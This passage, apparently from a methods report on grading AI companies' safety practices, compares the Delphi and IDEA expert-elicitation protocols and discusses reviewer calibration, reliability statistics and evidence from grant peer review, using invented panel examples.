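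The order of the steps seems to matter less than IDEA's designers thought. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) put the four questions to 550 people online, asking some for the best guess first and others for it last. The order significantly affected the accuracy of the best guess in only one of nine tests. When the three experiments were pooled, best guesses were slightly more accurate if given last (by 0.285 standard deviations). The order had no detectable effect on how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the truth. After rescaling to 80%, the ranges contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time, about as often as those of the epidemiologists and ecologists.

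A convenor who wants only a better best guess would therefore gain little from the three extra questions, and Mandel and colleagues point to other methods that improve the guess more for the same effort. The four steps are worth the time when the convenor also needs to know how uncertain each reviewer is, but it would be prudent to assume that an 80% range contains the truth about two times in three.

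### Spreading probabilities over the grades

A range is an awkward way to express uncertainty about a letter grade. There are only five letters, so a reviewer who answers "between B and D" covers most of the scale without indicating which grade the company probably deserves.

*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) describes a better fit. People see the whole range of possible outcomes divided into intervals and estimate how likely each interval is to contain the true answer. They were less overconfident than people who gave conventional ranges, whatever the size of the intervals. Those who had used the method also gave wider ranges when they went back to ordinary 90% questions afterwards. Letter grades come already divided into intervals, so a reviewer could simply spread 100% over them. Here are two invented reviewers grading the same company:

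| Reviewer | A | B | C | D | F | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Second | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.18 |

Both reviewers would submit a C to the Future of Life Institute's Index, although the second is very unsure which grade the company deserves. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of a C, 20% each for a B and a D, and 5% each for an A and an F, which the convenor can publish beside the mean. The reviewers don't need pluses and minuses, since a reviewer undecided between a B and a C can put 50% on each, for a mean of 2.5.

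The convenor has to explain what these percentages mean, because a value judgement has no true answer to be uncertain about. One workable wording is "If you could read all the company's internal documents on this topic, how likely is it that you would give each grade?" The percentages then express uncertainty about facts the reviewer can't see. With this wording, a reviewer who found almost no public evidence in the Index's governance domain could have spread the percentages widely. If the convenor thinks that silence itself deserves a low grade, the convenor should state that in the grading scale. The evidence that this format reduces overconfidence comes from questions with true answers, so nobody knows whether it does the same for grades.

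Each first answer also needs a rationale. Courtney Jones, Geange and colleagues (2023), in *IDEAcology*, describe a free web platform for running IDEA that prompts experts for their reasons and shows them their estimates as a graph. They also warn that ordinary survey software may give each expert a new anonymous identifier every round, which prevents the convenor from matching first answers to revised ones. Letting each reviewer keep one code name throughout avoids this.

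### Scoring before any contact

Under IDEA, experts mustn't discuss the questions with one another until everyone has submitted a first estimate. They can and should talk to anyone else and use any source they like. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background information until after the first round, because experts may anchor on the numbers in it, including irrelevant ones. A safety panel can't hold back the evidence sheets, since its reviewers need them, but the convenor can leave last year's grades and other organisations' ratings off the sheets.

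Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, measured how people's estimates change when they see one another's answers. In sessions of twelve, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and was paid for accuracy. Between answers, depending on the question, the students saw nothing, the average of the group's last answers, or all twelve of those answers.

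A few students' first guesses were wildly high, so Lorenz and colleagues averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale. That average was closer to the truth than individual first answers in 77% of cases. After students saw the others' answers, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the error of the group's average didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers, so a range around the middle answers had to include about one more person at each end to contain it than in groups without feedback.

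An identity that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem explains how answers can converge without getting better as a group. If $T$ is the truth, $x_i$ are the individual answers and $\bar{x}$ is their average, then

$$(\bar{x}-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of a panel's average grade equals the reviewers' average squared error minus the variance of their grades. If a company deserves a D (1.0) and three reviewers give it a B, a C and a D, their average is a C, one point too high. If they then compare grades and all settle on a C, their average squared error falls from 1.67 to 1 and the variance falls from 0.67 to 0. The panel's average is still one point too high, but the panel now looks unanimous.

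Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that Lorenz's students needed to see each other's reasons as well as their numbers. They gave 16 estimation questions to students at the University of Pennsylvania, who answered alone and then discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, with everyone's first answers on the screen. On 75% of the questions, the students' second answers were significantly more accurate than their first, and on 69% they were more accurate than the answers of other students who worked alone.

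These results conflict less than they seem to. Gürçay and colleagues' percentages measure how close individual students came to the truth, while Lorenz and colleagues' main result is about the group's average. As the identity shows, individuals can improve without the average improving. Both teams collected private answers before allowing any contact, so neither experiment supports letting reviewers talk before scoring.

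Whether contact helps may also depend on how the first answers are distributed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and found that the effect depended on this distribution in combination with how far a few people dominated the flow of influence. A convenor can check the distribution only by collecting first estimates. Collecting private scores first also leaves the option of a later discussion, as in Delphi and IDEA, whereas private scores can't be recovered once a discussion has taken place.

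### What averaging can do when errors are correlated

Private scoring removes one cause of shared error, but others remain, such as a fact missing from everyone's evidence sheet or a professional background shared by most of the panel. The earlier error formula treated the panel's bias as one fixed number, but a panel may be too harsh on one company and too lenient on another. This variation appears as correlation between the reviewers' errors.

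Let each reviewer's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors contains $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right] = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

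Adding reviewers shrinks only the last term. With seven reviewers and an invented error variance of 0.50 on the grade-point scale, the standard error of their average is 0.27 if their errors are uncorrelated and 0.45 if the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, adding more reviewers cannot bring the standard error below 0.39. The seven reviewers' average is only as precise as that of 2.5 independent reviewers, and an infinitely large panel would match only 3.3.

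The spread of the panel's grades doesn't reveal how much error the reviewers share. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance among the reviewers would be about 0.35, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.22, half the true one. Contact before scoring makes this underestimate worse. Suppose it halves each reviewer's error variance to 0.25 but, as in Lorenz's experiment, leaves the average no more accurate. The correlation would then have to be 0.77, and the same calculation would give a standard error of 0.09.

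A more varied panel can therefore help more than a larger one. In the invented example, going from seven reviewers to twenty would lower the standard error from 0.45 to 0.41, while keeping seven and cutting the correlation to 0.1 would lower it to 0.34. Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 participants and advise convenors to be "especially vigorous" in recruiting people of different ages, cultures and specialisms. The convenor of a safety-grading panel could also have two staff members compile evidence separately, so that one person's mistake doesn't affect every reviewer.

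### Measuring agreement

With the private grades in hand, the convenor can measure reliability. Reviewer $i$'s grade for company $c$ in one domain has four parts:

$$g_{ic} = \mu + a_c + r_i + e_{ic}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average grade, $a_c$ is how far company $c$ stands above or below it, and $r_i$ is how lenient or severe reviewer $i$ is towards every company. The remainder, $e_{ic}$, includes effects such as one reviewer's particular dislike of one company's whistleblowing policy.

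The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between companies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the variance is 0.50 between companies, 0.10 between reviewers' severity and 0.40 left over. A single reviewer's grades then have a reliability of 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10 + 0.40) = 0.50. Averaging $n$ reviewers divides the last two variances by $n$:

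$$R_n = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2)/n}.$$

That gives 0.75 for three reviewers and 0.875 for seven. A convenor who cares only about the ranking can leave out the severity term, because a reviewer who is equally harsh to every developer doesn't change the order. The term has to stay in for grades on an absolute scale, like the Index's.

Weighted kappa measures agreement between two reviewers, penalising a disagreement more the further apart their grades are, usually by the square of the distance. The ordinary kappa used for yes-or-no indicators would treat a B against a C the same as an A against an F. Suppose one reviewer grades nine companies B, B, C, C, D, D, D, F, F, and another grades them B, C, C, D, D, F, D, F, F. They agree on six, and ordinary kappa is 0.55. But where they disagree, the two grades are only one letter apart, so the average squared difference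 is 0.33, compared with 2.23 if each reviewer's grades were assigned to the companies at random. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.33/2.23, or 0.85. For a panel of seven, the convenor can report the average over all 21 pairs of reviewers.

Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar ratio but handles any number of reviewers at once and allows for missing grades, for example when a reviewer does not grade a company they have advised. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between grades for the same company to the average squared difference between any two grades in the whole set. It has the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means agreement is worse than chance. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) cites the customary thresholds of 0.8 for reliable data and 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

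These thresholds apply to individual graders. In the invented example, alpha would be about 0.50, which is below both thresholds, but the average of the seven reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.875. Publishing both figures shows how much the reviewers differ without making the panel's grade look less reliable than it is.

None of the three statistics detects shared error. If all the reviewers are too generous to the same company, the mistake counts as a difference between companies. Suppose 0.15 of the 0.50 variance between companies were shared error. The panel's reliability would still be 0.875, but only 61% of the variance in its average grades would reflect real differences.

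### How large a gap between companies has to be

Readers of an index mostly want to know which company did better. When the same seven reviewers grade both companies, their severity cancels out of the gap and only the leftover variance matters. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.40}{7}} \approx 0.34.$$

The gap between two companies' scores would have to be about 0.66 points, or roughly two steps on the Index's scale, to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Two companies that deserved the same grade would score at least 0.3 points (one full step) apart more than a third of the time.

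In the Index's safety frameworks domain, Google DeepMind has a C and Meta a C-. If the letters follow the boundaries described earlier, the underlying averages are less than 0.6 apart, and with these invented variances a gap that small could come from reviewer error alone. Averaging six domains makes the overall scores steadier. If the reviewers' errors were independent from domain to domain, the standard error of an overall gap would be 0.14, still about fourteen times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The standard error would be larger if a reviewer who was too kind to a company in one domain tended to be too kind to it in the others.

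The Index's real variances are not public. The institute could calculate all three for each domain and publish them without revealing who gave which grade.

The published letters give a rough idea of how far apart the companies are. In safety frameworks, the variance of the nine letters is about 0.97 on the grade-point scale, but only about 0.18 among the top four companies. If the reviewers' own errors were as large as in the example, the panel's reliability would be about 0.93 for all nine companies and 0.64 for the top four. So a panel can be very good at separating Anthropic from Mistral but poor at ordering the companies that readers most often compare.

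### Agreement among grant reviewers

Reviewers of research grants do a similar job, reading long documents and turning many strengths and weaknesses into one score, and studies have found little agreement among them. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. Carnes and Pier had earlier put Krippendorff's alpha for individual NIH reviewers at 0.084, barely above chance.

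Part of the trouble was that reviewers converted strengths and weaknesses into scores differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but three weaknesses might lower one reviewer's score far more than another's, even though all of them had received the same instructions. The Index similarly leaves its reviewers to convert as many as ten indicators into one letter grade.

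The finding of no agreement comes only from applications good enough for the NIH to fund, some at once and the others after revision, according to UW–Madison, where Pier did the work. Reviewers who can't tell good proposals from excellent ones might still spot a bad one. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee tested this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to a biomedical research programme, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, it dropped sharply and was sometimes zero.

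If safety reviewers were as reliable as that, the average of seven would have a reliability of 0.80 to 0.84, and a panel would need 12 to 16 members to reach 0.90. Reliability has been lower at other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings in nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. Safety grading could fall anywhere in this range. The Index's companies differ more than a set of fundable grant proposals, which should make its scores more reliable, but its reviewers have fewer established standards to go by.

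Adding reviewers would improve precision, but slowly. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* criticises an NIH advisory group for recommending "optimally 4 or more" reviewers without explaining how many a given precision requires. For safety grades, that number is easy to calculate once the leftover variance is known. With the invented variance of 0.40, reducing the standard error of the gap between two companies to 0.10 would take 80 reviewers. A convenor who can't recruit that many would do better to publish broader bands, or to mark companies as tied when the gap between them is within the noise.

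Choosing reviewers who are likely to agree may do little to improve the scores. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, tested whether factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another were linked to agreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Several factors were statistically significant, but most of the effects were small. If similar reviewers do agree more, it may be because they make similar mistakes, and the average is then no more accurate.

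Some disagreement is also useful. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of agreement in grant review, points out that no reviewer has a complete overview of a field and that different reviewers bring different expertise. On a safety panel, a biosecurity specialist may rightly mark down a threat model that looks fine to a lawyer. But if two reviewers list the same flaws and one gives a C and the other an F, they differ in how severely they grade. The convenor can tell these cases apart by reading the first-round rationales. To catch differences in severity before grading starts, the convenor could have everyone grade two or three superseded frameworks as practice and compare how much each reviewer deducts for the same flaw.

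## Feedback, discussion and revision in Delphi and IDEA

Delphi and IDEA differ in what the convenor shows the panel after collecting the private grades and rationales, whether reviewers may talk to one another, and when the convenor stops asking for revised grades.

### The two procedures

Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In 1953 its researchers Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer had experts answer a set of questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. They published the method in 1963. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three defining features. Experts answer anonymously, so nobody has to defer to a dominant colleague. They communicate only through the organisers' summaries, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so every opinion counts and nobody has to agree with the group.

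Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the full procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Panellists name the issues they think matter, and the facilitator turns these into a questionnaire.
2. Each panellist answers it privately, in numbers.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers, without names.
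4. Panellists answer again. The facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles for a written reason, and circulates it unsigned.
5. The facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers settle, then takes the mean or median of the last round.

Most studies skip the first step, stop after two or three rounds, and often leave out the reasons.

IDEA grew out of work by Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne. Their *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) describes an early version that built on Cooke's methods and aimed to limit the influence of dominant group members. Anca Hanea, Burgman and others set out IDEA in 2016, and Victoria Hemming led the 2018 practical guide. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate the parameters of risk models.

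In IDEA, each expert first investigates the questions alone and submits private answers, with ranges and reasons. The facilitator checks them for slips, such as a number in the wrong box, and sends the group a graph of every member's answer under a code name, along with the average and everyone's comments. The group then discusses the results, in a meeting or through messages that the facilitator relays. The facilitator asks the experts with the highest and lowest answers to explain their reasoning, and rewrites any question that experts interpreted differently. Each expert then privately submits a second answer, which may be the same as the first, and the convenor combines the second answers mathematically.

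| | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Private | Private, with ranges and reasons |
| Feedback | Median and quartiles, sometimes reasons | Every answer under a code name, the average and all comments |
| Contact | Only through the facilitator's summaries | Open discussion, live or relayed |
| Rounds | Two or more, until answers settle or the organiser declares a consensus | Two |
| Final answer | Mean or median of the last round | Mathematical pool of the second answers |

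Delphi and IDEA differ mainly in the purpose of the exchange between experts. Dalkey noted that opinions in a Delphi panel may still differ widely at the end, and Rowe and Wright warn against extra rounds that would force a consensus on people with good grounds for disagreeing. Many users have sought consensus anyway. Harold Sackman, also of RAND, examined about 150 Delphi studies and wrote in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that they typically produced a report that the experts agreed.

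IDEA's designers want the discussion to clarify wording and bring out evidence. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, 33 participants used IDEA to score new developments in AI, national security and human enhancement. The organisers sought agreement only on the meaning of technical terms and kept scores anonymous in both rounds. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* followed the same rules because peer pressure can distort individual judgements.

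### One company's grade over two rounds

Suppose seven reviewers grade an invented company on whether its safety committee's power to stop a release is strong enough for the models the company now sells. Its framework lets the committee halt any release, but an appendix lets the chief executive overrule the committee in writing. Each reviewer here gives one letter grade, though a real form would also let them spread percentages over the grades.

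| Code name | First grade | Reason given | Second grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | B | The committee can halt a release | C |
| Birch | B | The committee delayed a release last year | B |
| Cedar | C | The chief executive can overrule the committee | C |
| Elm | C | The power is real but has no outside check | C |
| Fir | D | The committee has no say over models used only inside the company | C |
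| Oak | D | An executive override makes the committee advisory | D |
| Hazel | F | The framework gives nobody the power to stop a release | D |

The first grades average 1.71, with a standard deviation of 1.11. The facilitator circulates all seven grades and reasons under the code names. Hazel's reason puzzles the others until they learn that Hazel had read a version of the framework that the company has since replaced. Ash had missed the appendix. Fir asks whether "release" includes use inside the company, and the facilitator tells everyone that it means public release only. Birch and Oak argue about how much an override matters if no chief executive has ever used it, and neither persuades the other.

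The second grades are one B, four Cs and two Ds, with an average of 1.86 and a standard deviation of 0.69. Both rounds average a C- on the Index's scale, so the letter grade doesn't show what the discussion corrected. The first grades included an F from someone with the wrong document, a B from someone who had missed the override, and a D for something outside the question. The remaining spread comes mostly from a real disagreement about executive overrides, which the convenor can publish with the grade.

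A Delphi panel that received only statistics would have learned that the median was a C and that the middle answers ranged from D to B. Hazel would have known that an F was lower than most grades but not why, and might have moved to a D or a C without opening the right document. The final results could have been similar.

### Evidence from RAND's laboratory

Dalkey's experiments were the first thorough test of Delphi. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, without looking anything up. Between rounds they saw their group's median and quartiles. From the first round to the second, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. Dalkey called the gain "not particularly impressive".

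People might improve just by thinking again, so he also asked two groups the same 20 questions twice without showing them any feedback. One group's median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and the other's improved on four and got worse on seven. These two groups then received feedback before a third round, in which one improved on nine questions and got worse on five, and the other improved on six and got worse on six. A comparison group that got feedback from the start improved on eight and got worse on five. With only 20 questions per group, chance could explain much of this.

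Face-to-face discussion did no better than anonymous questionnaires or feedback on the group's answers. Two groups of five graduate students working at RAND answered some questions by discussion and others by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 of 20 questions, which is not a statistically significant difference. In another experiment, 23 people answered, saw the group's median and quartiles, answered again, and then talked in groups of two or three before answering a third time. Feedback improved eight of the 20 medians and worsened four, while talking improved nine and worsened eight.

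Dalkey also found no benefit from circulating written reasons, but Rowe and Wright found one in a 1996 experiment. People who saw one another's reasons, but no averages, improved more than people who saw averages or nothing. They changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. Dalkey's subjects were students guessing at almanac facts, who may have had few useful reasons to share. Safety reviewers have more to share, since they can cite a page number as a reason.

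### Rowe and Wright's count

In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using several experts. In 12 studies, Delphi was more accurate than its own first round or than a statistical group, in which people answer separately and their answers are averaged. It was less accurate in two studies and about equal in two.

Only five of the 12 wins for Delphi were statistically significant, and two of those studies may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that was not significant. In the last two, it helped only under certain conditions. One found that panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on other questions. The other found gains in predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would happen. Counting those seven as undecided leaves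 five wins, two losses and nine undecided studies.

In one of the ties, the panellists all had the same information, so, as Rowe and Wright remark, they had nothing new to tell one another through Delphi. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Index also share one set of evidence sheets, so they can correct one another's reading but have less new evidence to exchange. They would probably gain more from the discussion if the convenor asked each of them to look for further evidence in their own specialism before the first round.

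Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. In a ninth study, Delphi did better on almanac questions while meetings did better on forecasts. The gap between Delphi and other structured methods is much smaller. In the nominal group technique, as in IDEA, people estimate privately, talk, and then make private final estimates. According to Rowe and Wright, this technique did better than Delphi in two studies, worse in one and about as well in three. They prefer Delphi largely because it is cheap and nobody has to travel.

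### A test of IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on forecasts that could be checked against later outcomes. They asked 14 questions about the reef in 2016, such as how many coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count at one site. Seventy-six people completed the first round over two weeks, and the team randomly divided them into eight groups of nine or ten. The groups then had about ten days to send comments to the facilitator, who emailed them a digest each day. Fifty-eight people completed the second round. Only 13 questions had usable answers because the authority that counted stranded turtles changed its methods midway.

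The discussion caught mistakes that averaging would not have fixed. One participant had entered 60 starfish after confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6. Another had mistaken the reef's location. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording beforehand.

To score best guesses, the team rescaled each question so that the panel's lowest guess was 0 and its highest was 1. A participant's error was then

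$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\log_{10}\frac{x_n+1}{b_n+1}\right|,$$

where $b_n$ is the rescaled guess on question $n$, $x_n$ the rescaled truth and $N$ the number of questions. A perfect score is 0, and a guess at the opposite end of the panel's range from the truth scores about 0.30. The typical group's error fell from 0.031 in the first round to 0.027 in the second. When the truth is near the bottom of the range, that is the difference between missing by 7.4% of the range and missing by 6.4%. The typical individual still had an error of 0.035 after revising.

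Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Groups gained less. When a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth a median of 52% of the time (confidence interval 44% to 60%), which is not clearly different from chance. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, a difference of one question out of 13.

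Because the study had no control group, the improvement might have come from answering twice. Dalkey's students did not improve by answering twice, but they answered from memory, while the reef participants could follow the news. Reports of coral bleaching spread during the discussion period, and estimates of bleaching typically rose. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink. If anything, people tended to keep their first answers, typically changing three best guesses out of 13.

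Judging published research is probably the task most similar to grading a safety framework. In the repliCATS project, groups used IDEA to judge whether published findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that the protocol has helped groups predict this accurately. Like safety reviewers, participants have to decide how far to trust a document written to persuade. But repeating a study can show whether their predictions were right, and there is no similar test of a company's safety grade.

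### Why a narrower spread proves little

The second-round grades in the invented example are closer together than the first-round grades. The spread can shrink because reviewers corrected mistakes, because they gave way to the majority, or because the reviewers with extreme views left. The standard deviation can be the same in each case, so a convenor can't tell from it alone whether the smaller spread is progress.

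Dalkey's data show that the source of agreement matters. In the first round, before any feedback, questions on which the students' answers were close together had smaller errors on average, though the link was loose for any single question (a correlation of 0.26). After feedback, the answers moved closer together without becoming correspondingly more accurate, so the same spread went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. He found that people's answers were pulled towards both the group's median and the truth, and that the pull of the median was much stronger.

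His explanation of why groups improve at all is that some people hold out and others move. The holdouts were more accurate to begin with, so as the others drifted towards the middle, the average moved in the holdouts' direction. Let a share $p$ of the panel hold out with an average grade of $M_h$, and let the others start at an average of $M_s$. If the others move a fraction $k$ of the way to the panel's average, that average shifts by

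$$k\,p(1-p)(M_h - M_s).$$

This helps only if the holdouts are right. Suppose three strict reviewers give a D and refuse to move, while four lenient ones give a B and move halfway to the panel's average. The average falls from 2.14 to 1.90, or from a C to a C- on the Index's scale. If the question is factual, the strict reviewers may have held out because they knew something, but if it is a value judgement, they may just be stubborn, in which case their temperament lowers the company's grade.

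*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the standard use of IDEA assumes experts judge independently, so the earlier warning about treating correlated grades as independent applies here too. In the invented example, a convenor who made that assumption would report a standard error of 0.42 after the first round and 0.26 after the second. Some of that gain in precision is real, because Hazel and Ash corrected mistakes, but no formula applied to the second-round grades can determine how much. The convenor should therefore publish both rounds.

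How a convenor pools ranges can also create false precision. The reef study team averaged the lower ends of the experts' ranges and, separately, the upper ends. Suppose one reviewer gives an 80% range of 10 to 30 days for the publication of a risk report and another gives 50 to 70. Averaging the ends produces 30 to 50 days, which neither reviewer expects. If each reviewer leaves a 10% chance on either side of their range, averaging their probabilities gives those days at most a 10% chance, but the pooled range is presented as an 80% range. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, cites a finding that averaging the ends was statistically accurate in only 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the probabilities gives wider ranges that better reflect the experts' uncertainty.

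### Conformity, dropouts and late thresholds

Anonymity is the usual remedy for deference to prestigious names, but it is hard to maintain in a small field. Other reviewers will recognise someone who has spent years writing about whistleblowers from their paragraph on the subject. In a live discussion, anyone who argues for strictness more or less reveals their grade. To reduce the influence of status, the facilitator can paraphrase rationales before circulating them and hold the discussion in writing, as the reef study did.

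The majority's influence is harder to remove, since showing people the average is part of the method. Dalkey proposed telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, so that people with unusual answers would know it without having a target to move to. Giving the reasons before the grades might have a similar effect. A convenor can also ask everyone who changes a grade whether a fact, a clarified question or an argument prompted the change. If a reviewer can only answer "the others were lower", the facilitator should ask them to reconsider the change.

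How often people change their minds is a poor measure of whether a discussion worked. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), group size affected how likely people were to change their opinions but not how much the changes improved those opinions.

Dropouts can change a panel's average grade even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose Ash and Birch, who both gave a B, leave after the first round. The published average would fall from 1.71 for seven reviewers to 1.60 for five, as though discussion had made the panel stricter. But the five who stayed became more lenient, and their average rose from 1.20 to 1.60. The convenor should compare rounds only for people who completed both, and report how many left and the grades they gave in the first round.

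In the reef study, 24% of participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. Their first-round answers were as accurate as everyone else's, but including those unrevised answers in the second round made the groups perform slightly worse. Hemming and colleagues recommend leaving such answers out, partly because people who withdraw no longer endorse them. At the same rate of withdrawal, a convenor who wants seven final grades would need to start with about ten reviewers.

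Consensus thresholds are easy to abuse, because there are many to choose from and a convenor can pick one after seeing the grades to get the result they want. In the invented panel, six of the seven first-round grades were within one letter of the median. A convenor who defined consensus as three quarters of the panel being within one letter of the median could have declared it after the first round, while Hazel was still relying on the wrong document. Under a rule that 70% must give the same letter, the panel would not have reached consensus even after the second round, when four of the seven gave a C.

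The simplest defence is to fix the number of rounds in advance, as IDEA does. A convenor who prefers Delphi can set a stopping rule in advance, such as ending polling when the average moves by less than 0.1 between rounds, or after three rounds at most. Rowe and Wright consider three structured rounds generally enough. One study they cite found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while another found gains up to the fourth.

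### Sackman's critique

Sackman judged Delphi against the professional standards for psychological tests and found that its users seldom tested their questionnaires beforehand, chose experts unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. He called the result manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus, and noted that the study's director decides when the answers have converged enough. He recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound.

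Sackman also attacked the comparisons that favoured Delphi. Dalkey had chosen the leaders of his discussion groups at random, and a 1966 dissertation that Delphi's supporters often cited had used discussion groups without leaders. A meeting with a competent chair might have done better. Sackman pointed to a 1970 study of software estimates in which the face-to-face group produced consistently better results.

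Later work partly answers this criticism. Most of the studies in Rowe and Wright's comparison of Delphi with ordinary meetings came out after 1975, and they mostly favour Delphi. But Rowe and Wright concede that researchers tend to use students and simplified versions of the method, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to experts. IDEA also partly answers the complaint about vague questions, since its discussion exposed two ambiguous questions in the reef study.

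Sackman's point about accountability applies to safety grading. He observed that in a Delphi study the director only reports what the experts said, the experts are anonymous, and the user can claim to have followed the best advice available, so nobody answers for the result. A company with an F from such a panel would have reason to complain. But reviewers can be anonymous to one another without being anonymous to the public. The convenor can name the panel, as the Index does, and publish every rationale under the reviewer's code name, with the first and second grades beside it.

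His other criticism was that users trust a result because experts produced it, which he called the expert halo. Graduate students in his own classes ranked future advances in automation in much the same order as RAND's experts, with a correlation of about 0.70, though he admitted that the exercise was informal and that the students answered about six years later. The reef study partly supports him, since neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy there. A better procedure doesn't remove the halo and might strengthen it, because an F from professors who followed a published protocol sounds more authoritative than an F from professors who didn't.

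### Grades with no true answer

The accuracy results apply to the parts of a safety grade that have a true answer. Reviewers who misread a framework can correct themselves after a discussion, much as the reef participants did. A second round should slightly improve forecasts of a company's conduct. One of the studies found gains on "when" questions but not on "if" questions, which is another reason to ask how many days a risk report will take instead of whether it will appear on time.

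None of the win counts covers value judgements, so they don't support the horizon scans' use of IDEA to score emerging issues. The procedure can still help with value judgements, because it lets reviewers learn whether they disagree about the company or about what a company owes the public.

Dalkey thought that value judgements might have a weak kind of correctness, and proposed three signs of it: individual answers cluster instead of scattering at random, answers converge after feedback, and similar groups reach similar judgements. A grading panel could check for all three, but reviewers who share a professional background would probably show all three signs even if their grades were wrong.

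He also reported some evidence that people who express purely personal values converge very little after seeing the group's answers. If safety reviewers' value grades converge sharply, either the reviewers had been disagreeing about facts or some of them gave in to the group. In the invented panel, Ash, Fir and Hazel changed their grades because of an appendix, a definition and an outdated document, while Birch and Oak, who disagreed about executive overrides, kept their grades of B and D.

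## Testing graders on questions with known answers

A convenor who runs Delphi or IDEA still doesn't know which reviewers to trust, since neither long experience nor a refusal to change an answer shows who is right. Cooke's classical model tests reviewers by asking them about ten calibration questions along with the questions the panel has to settle. The convenor then compares their answers to the calibration questions with the correct ones.

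### Scoring accuracy

For each calibration question, an expert gives three numbers, the 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, an even chance of falling above or below the second, and a 5% chance of exceeding the third. For example, an expert asked how many days a company will take to publish a promised risk report might answer 20, 30 and 50.

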